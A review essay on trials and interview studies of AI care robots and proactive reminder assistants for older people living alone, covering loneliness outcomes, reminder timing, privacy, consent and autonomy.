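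At the end of the trial, the robot group wrote about their experiences in their own words. The researchers identified 42 points in the answers: 17 about emotional support, 11 about mental stimulation, 9 about help with daily life and 5 about contact with others. A 72-year-old man wrote, "Even though I am aware of my schedule, it helped to be reminded." A system that stayed silent because it correctly inferred that he remembered his appointments would have deprived him of a reminder he found helpful.

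### Two months with a care robot in South Korea

*Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026) reports a study of 60 older South Koreans who lived alone. For two months, 30 had an AI care robot and 30 were in a control group. According to Zhang and Qin's summary, changes in isolation, loneliness and depression significantly favoured the robot group. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, and significant results from groups this small tend to overstate the true benefit.

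In interviews, participants attributed the improvement to the robot's presence, its emotional companionship, a restored routine and greater self-confidence. A robot can restore a routine without inferring anything, and one that speaks at the same time every day may do this better than one that waits for the right moment. An 84-year-old man in the Tokyo trial similarly wrote that greetings at set times gave his life a good rhythm.

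### Comfort without understanding

A benefit in a controlled trial doesn't show that the system understood the person. PARO, a robotic seal, can't hold a conversation or work out why someone is lonely. Yet the 7-point difference that Murayama and Takase used in planning their study came from an earlier randomised trial of PARO, and it was more than twice the difference they found with human operators writing the replies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the PARO trial took place in a rest home and hospital setting, but PARO didn't need to understand language to have an effect.

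Even letters may help, though they aren't timed to arrive when the reader needs them most. In one study that Bergsträsser and colleagues reviewed, older members of faith communities became less lonely after receiving letters from nursing students.

People can also value help that comes at the wrong time. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* interviewed older people who had used a robot that gave reminders and suggestions. One Dutch participant said that "the reminders do not always match the situation" but that it was nice to get one. Another user needed her medicine at a time that depended on when she finished dinner, which the system couldn't track. If researchers had asked only whether the reminders were useful, they might have missed that some didn't fit the situation.

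Simple robots don't comfort everyone. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling gave a robot dinosaur to 29 older people and found that changes in how much they used it were unrelated to loneliness. Some measures of acceptance fell, particularly among people with less social support. The researchers suggest that talking to a machine may make some people more aware of being lonely, but the study can't test this because it had no comparison group.

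### What a null result can mean

*AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies. Six reported significantly less loneliness and three did not. Of those three, one offered a single session and another lasted a week. The third, *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021), tested the Pepper robot in care homes. It comes closer than the other robot trials to testing whether it helps for a robot to know something about the person.

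In one trial, care home residents in England and Japan either spent up to 18 hours with a Pepper robot over two weeks or had no robot. One version of the robot's software started with information about the resident's culture. With an English resident, it might talk about football and suggest a related video. If the resident liked sumo wrestling, it would guess that they might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture too. The other version started from general guesses and didn't make such connections, although it also learned from the resident's answers. Residents didn't know which version they had.

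| Group | People | Loneliness before and after (8 to 32) | Emotional wellbeing before and after (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with more knowledge | 12 | 14.9 → 14.3 | 83.0 → 89.3 |
| Robot with less knowledge | 11 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 74.2 → 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 15.7 → 16.5 | 82.8 → 67.6 |

The changes in loneliness did not differ significantly. Emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the more knowledgeable robot than with none, but largely because wellbeing fell by 15 points among the ten people without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get a robot.

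The extra knowledge could still be useful. With 11 or 12 people in each robot group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations. At the end of the trial, residents also gave the two robots similar scores for cultural competence, 22.4 and 21.3 out of 28, so the difference in knowledge may have been too slight for them to notice.

A system could also understand someone well without making them less lonely. Suppose an assistant correctly detects on ten evenings that the 81-year-old woman has forgotten her tablets, and she takes them each time. Her blood pressure may improve, but she still misses her friends, and her loneliness score stays the same.

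### A trial that would isolate understanding

To find out whether understanding contributes to a benefit, researchers would have to vary the understanding and keep everything else the same. They could do it like this:

1. Everyone gets the same device, with the same voice and the same set of prompts, such as a suggestion to have a drink or ring a friend.
2. In some weeks, the system infers when to speak. In other weeks, it gives the same number of prompts at random times or at fixed times. Chance decides the order of the weeks.
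3. Nobody tells the participants which schedule is running.
4. Someone who knows the person looks at a short record of what was happening at each prompt and rates how apt it was, without knowing the schedule. The person rates a few prompts too.
5. The researchers record what the person did after each prompt and how they fared over the whole period.

The number of prompts has to be the same in each condition because more prompts also mean more company. It is useful to compare the system's timing with both random times and fixed times that the person has chosen. A system could beat random times just by knowing that a woman gets up at eight, but to beat fixed times she has chosen herself, it would have to detect something about the particular day.

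The ratings make it possible to separate understanding from benefit:

| Are inferred prompts more apt? | Do people do better with them? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Understanding contributed to the benefit |
| Yes | No | The system understood something, but this didn't affect the outcome |
| No | Yes | The timing helped in a way the ratings missed |
| No | No | The system's inferences added nothing useful |

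Testing for understanding this way could take far fewer people than testing for a benefit. If 20 per cent of randomly timed prompts and 40 per cent of inferred ones were apt, about 80 rated prompts of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, though researchers would need somewhat more in practice because prompts to the same person tend to resemble each other. Detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on depression by comparing separate groups would take about 250 people in each.

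Random timing is unsuitable for medication reminders because a person might take a second dose. Papadopoulos and colleagues left such reminders out of their trial because of ethical concerns. Suggestions to stretch or listen to music would be safer to test.

### Reminders that check before they speak

None of these robot trials compares prompts whose timing the robot infers with an equal number given at fixed or random times and rates each prompt. The Pepper trial kept the device the same and varied its knowledge, but the sessions were by appointment, so it didn't test when the robot should speak. The trial with people in chronic pain also gave both groups the same kind of device, but compared different routines.

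An older study of medication prompts bears more directly on timing. In *A study of medication-taking and unobtrusive, intelligent reminding* (2009), Hayes, Cobbinah and colleagues used vitamin C tablets as a harmless stand-in for medicine. Ten people aged 65 or older, who lived alone, took a tablet twice a day at times they had chosen. The study had three phases: no prompts, prompts at the set times, and prompts that depended on what sensors detected.

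In the last phase, the system stayed silent if the person had already taken the tablet from the pillbox, was in bed, was on the phone or had gone out. Otherwise it gave a prompt in the room where the person was and on a smartwatch. According to the review *Context-Aware Medical Systems within Healthcare Environments*, people took about 92 per cent of their tablets on time in this phase, significantly more than in the others.

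This result is encouraging, and it came from a pillbox sensor rather than people's opinions. But the study had only ten participants, and any habit that built up over the months would favour whichever phase came last. The study also didn't hold the number of prompts equal, and part of the gain may have come from putting the prompt where the person would notice it.

The system also had an easier problem than the one in the kitchen at eight o'clock, because its designers had already given it the goal and the pillbox showed whether the person had taken the tablet. A few fixed rules were therefore enough. The study suggests that a little accurate information about the current situation can make a reminder more effective, but it is not evidence that a system can work out an unstated need.

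Boot and Charness (2021), in *The Development of a Smart Reminder System to Promote Adherence*, describe plans for two clinical trials that would compare a smart reminder system with ordinary reminders. The system would try to predict when older people are about to stop using software that tests and trains their thinking, and support them before they do. This comparison would be fairer than one with no device, but to isolate the value of the predictions, the researchers would also need to give both groups the same number of prompts and the same motivational messages.

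## What older people say about unrequested help

A trial can show whether people benefit from reminders, but a designer also needs to know how much harm an unwanted reminder does. In the example of the tablets, a reminder was justified if there was at least a 20 per cent chance that the woman needed it. If an unneeded reminder humiliates her and does 12 times as much harm as the example assumed, that chance has to be at least 75 per cent. The infection and fall alerts described earlier are right much less often than that.

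Interviews can show what this harm consists of but can't measure it. They also reveal objections unrelated to accuracy, because people sometimes resent help even when the system is right.

### Talkative when alone, quiet in company

*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) describes four workshops with 28 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86. A researcher chatted for two minutes with a robot that ran on GPT-3.5. The groups then discussed six everyday scenes, such as a woman sitting sadly in her kitchen and friends playing cards.

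The participants welcomed a good deal of initiative from the robot. They wanted it to offer the weather and the news in the morning, mention a doctor's appointment, remember their families and ask follow-up questions, but to stay silent when they had guests. One man also wanted to discuss the evening with it afterwards, so it would have to listen to the guests' conversation, and they might not have agreed to being listened to.

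The robot needs much less understanding to stay quiet when visitors are present than to work out why someone has stopped at a cupboard. To stay quiet at the right time, it mainly has to tell visitors from a television.

Irfan and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people found a robot's unprompted behaviour too talkative, rude, intrusive or patronising, or saw it as a threat to their independence. Better timing and wording would make the robot less disruptive and rude, but someone who feels that an offer of help threatens her independence may still feel that way when the offer is well timed.

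Research on people of all ages supports part of this. According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), whether people welcome an intervention depends on its timing and usefulness, what they are doing, who is with them, and how much initiative they generally like a system to take. Systems can give people more control by asking or explaining before acting.

### Before and after memory problems begin

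For *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), Chang, Reig and colleagues interviewed 16 older Americans who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a family carer. Most lived on low incomes. The researchers showed them storyboards in which an agent acts unasked, for example by pointing out a repeated step in a recipe or telling a daughter that her mother hasn't washed for days.

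Many of the healthy participants did not want such an agent yet. They saw using one as giving up control, and some worried that it would make dementia more likely. A 71-year-old man said that other people might forget a bill but he didn't, although he had reported memory problems on the questionnaire. He may well be right about his bills, but if he isn't, he will regard a correct reminder as a false alarm.

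People with memory problems were more willing to accept unrequested help. One woman had run her coffee machine without the pot under it and said she wouldn't mind an agent pointing out such mistakes. Several wanted the agent to speak up for them when they could no longer do so themselves, whereas the healthy participants mostly wanted it to stay in the background. Carers wanted help too, but feared constant alerts.

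This suggests that unneeded prompts may do less harm once people recognise that they need help. However, the healthy group saw storyboards about healthy characters, while the pairs saw characters with impaired memory. Monitoring is easier to justify for someone who forgets things, so the storyboards could explain some of the difference. The people with memory problems also answered with their carers beside them, which may have made it harder to refuse help that would lighten the carer's work.

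The people interviewed wanted an agent that would know them deeply by the time they declined, but it could learn their normal habits only if they started using it while they were well. Chang and colleagues suggest that people adopt one earlier for ordinary jobs such as paying bills. An agent adopted after the decline has begun may treat the woman's missed meals as her normal routine.

### How an assistant should explain itself

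If an assistant speaks without being asked, the person may want to know why. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, tested different explanations with 140 older Americans. The experiment worked like this:

1. Everyone saw 16 storyboards about Arthur, an older man who lives alone with a fictional voice assistant. Half showed routine reminders, about things such as meals and errands, and half showed emergency alerts, such as a fire hazard.
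2. Each of the eight situations appeared twice. In one version, the assistant justified itself with something Arthur had told it earlier. In the other, it cited current readings from sensors in his home or on his body.
3. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 35, which heard the same facts in a warm, blunt, outgoing or reserved manner.
4. After every four storyboards, participants rated the assistant and its explanations on seven scales, including trust, empathy and intelligence.

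When it is time to take out the rubbish, for example, the warm assistant says it thought a reminder might be helpful, while the blunt one tells Arthur to take it out now.

The warm assistant scored higher than the blunt one on every scale except intelligence. A randomly chosen person from the warm assistant's group would give a higher rating than one from the blunt assistant's group about two times in three. In comments, people called the blunt assistant "rude", "condescending" and "nagging". One participant liked that the warm assistant did not make Arthur feel less capable. Ratings of the outgoing and reserved assistants did not differ overall.

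The source of the evidence made no detectable difference for routine reminders, but in emergencies participants preferred explanations based on sensors. Trust rose by 0.25 points and satisfaction with the explanation by 0.39 points on five-point scales, and intention to adopt the assistant rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. Some participants liked evidence they could verify, though some also worried about being monitored.

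A good explanation therefore seems to reduce the harm of speaking up, which would lower the threshold for doing so. But the warm manner also made people more willing to rely on the assistant when its evidence was the same. Mathur and colleagues note that the sensors in their storyboards were always right. If a stove sensor were faulty, a warm manner might lead people to trust the assistant more than they should.

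The type of explanation may matter more to someone with a poor memory. If the assistant tells the woman that the stove is on, she can go and look, but if it tells her that she asked for a reminder last week, she may have no way to check.

### What older people and care workers want in South Korea

The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two surveys by Kyung Hee University's AgeTech Research Institute, which Professor Kim Young-sun presented at the K-AgeTech forum in Seoul on 21 October. In September, the institute asked 104 people aged 65 and over, living in the community, what they wanted from AI that can act physically. The most common choice, at 32.7 per cent, was safety checks while using the bathroom or bathing. Help getting to the bathroom at night and responses to problems of cognitive decline, such as gas left on or wandering, each had 30.8 per cent. The gap is only two people,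 so the order means little.

The institute also surveyed 115 nursing-home workers in August and September. They most needed help with moving people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair, and rated this as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 out of 100. The most popular single function was walking alongside residents and supporting them to prevent falls, at 39.1 per cent.

The two groups may want different things partly because the workers look after frailer people, rather than because carers and older people disagree. Interviewing residents and staff in the same homes would separate these explanations.

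The requests also require different amounts of understanding. A robot that checks on a person in the bath has to judge for itself whether she is resting or has collapsed, whereas one that helps a worker lift someone can wait for an instruction.

Older people worried most that a robot would be hard to use (41.3 per cent), followed by the robot touching their body (31.7 per cent) and fewer people visiting them (29.8 per cent). Improving a robot's judgement would not remove the last fear, and a robot that does its job well could make it more likely to come true.

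### The sensing that people refuse

Many older Koreans wanted a safety check in the bathroom, where people are least likely to accept a camera. The data most useful for understanding a person's situation are often the data that person wants to keep private. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) finds the same conflict in earlier research. Older people wanted assistants to learn their preferences and notice more than their words, but noticing gestures may require a camera.

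Most of their conditions concerned who could learn what about them. In research that LaRubbio and colleagues review, older people wanted to share information only with those who needed it, and to stop an assistant from mentioning private matters when someone they didn't trust was nearby. They accepted more sharing if their health declined. The Swedish participants wanted the robot to recognise who was speaking before it revealed anything, and to delete information on request. Some worried about hackers and government surveillance.

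The table gives individual remarks from Chang and colleagues' interviews, which show how far people differ.

| Subject | In favour of the agent's involvement | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Spending mistakes | A man of 69 with memory problems thought his children should know if he made them often | A healthy man of 68 wanted the agent to stay out of people's finances |
| Unsafe driving | A healthy woman of 73 thought her mother-in-law might listen to an agent more than to her family | A woman of 71 with memory problems feared that her children could question the agent about her |
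| Days without washing | A carer of 20 called reporting it a breach of privacy, but an acceptable one because it could help | A healthy woman of 79 worried that someone could break into a smart home |

Some carers also wanted to control what the rest of the family learned. One man who had looked after his father wanted to know that his father could no longer manage money, but did not want the agent to tell everyone else.

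More intrusive sensors don't always give better information. A contact sensor on the woman's pillbox records very little about her life, but it detects whether she has opened the box more reliably than a microphone that runs all day. The contact sensor can't detect that her son's phone call upset her, though. If she refuses the microphone, the system will have less evidence of what she needs on many evenings, and it should stay silent more often instead of guessing.

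### Does help preserve independence?

The case for unrequested help starts from the difficulty of using assistants that wait for instructions. To set up a reminder, a person has to foresee that she will forget, plan what she will need to hear and when, and explain this to the device. London and colleagues observe that she may be losing these abilities. Zubatiy and colleagues write that users of the Google Home speakers had complete autonomy but often got little benefit from it. On this view, an assistant that takes over some of the planning lets a person keep her appointments and stay in her own home.

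People can stay in their own homes and still lose control of their lives there. In one of Chang and colleagues' storyboards, Felix has impaired memory and has wandered off before. When he walks to the front door while his wife is out shopping, the agent locks it and sends her a message. The agent has correctly inferred that he wants to leave, and locking the door may have saved his life, but it also imprisons him in his own home, perhaps on a day when he only wanted some air.

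The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how likely Felix is to get lost. It is also about how much he values safety, and better sensors can't settle that. Messaging his wife without using the lock would interfere with him less, but it would protect him only if she could reach him in time.

London and colleagues argue that a system with access to the most private parts of a person's life should act as that person's fiduciary, putting their interests first as a trustee must. This duty would restrict how a company could make money from the system. It also conflicts with what some carers want. People with memory problems hoped the system would defend their wishes, while carers wanted the final say because they felt responsible.

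### Agreeing before memory fails

People who agree to monitoring have to understand it and be able to change their minds later, and both become harder as memory declines. The healthy people wanted an agent that stays in the background, which could make this worse because, as London and colleagues warn, people can forget that an unobtrusive system is there. For example, a woman who agreed to a camera three years ago may no longer remember that it is recording her.

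A 70-year-old woman with memory problems suggested recording her wishes about the agent in her legal papers, as she would in a will, while she could still decide. She could then choose which decisions the agent may take part in and whom it may tell. This would protect her from relatives who might otherwise choose for her.

But people may predict their future wishes badly. The healthy participants resisted help that many of those with memory problems wanted, so someone might write a document at 65 that rules out help she would welcome at 80. She might also agree to a locked door and later find it frightening. A sensible compromise would be to treat the document as a starting point, ask her again in simple terms, and give weight to signs of distress. An agent would then have to tell whether she was objecting to the monitoring or was just in a bad mood, which is hard.

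### What people say and what they do

These studies probably overstate how readily people would accept today's systems. The agents in the storyboards were right about what had happened, and when the Swedish participants asked whether the robot could do something, the researchers said yes. No participant had to live with an assistant that was usually wrong. One man in Chang and colleagues' study had worn a fall alarm that went off if he hit it in his sleep, and he wanted a more intelligent one.

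People may also exaggerate their objections, since some fade with use. In Viranda and colleagues' three-day test, ratings of the voice agent's usefulness rose modestly after the first day, and sessions lasted six minutes on average. But the participants started those sessions themselves, so this is weak evidence about interruptions. Over longer periods, opinions can move either way. Mathur and colleagues cite research in which older people preferred different voice assistant personalities after longer use at home than after a short laboratory session. Many of the Korean Americans who tried Hyodol returned it.

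Behaviour alone can't show why people reject an assistant. Someone who unplugs a speaker may dislike its timing, its tone or the idea of needing it.

Few people in these studies resemble the woman at the cupboard, who is 81, lives alone and has a failing memory. Mathur and colleagues' participants were 66 on average and comfortable enough with computers to take part online. Twenty-two of the 28 Swedes lived with a partner. Of the nine people with memory problems in Chang and colleagues' study, only one lived alone, only one had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, and all were well enough to consent. None of the studies included people with advanced dementia, and people who hate the idea of a talking robot are unlikely to volunteer to help design one.
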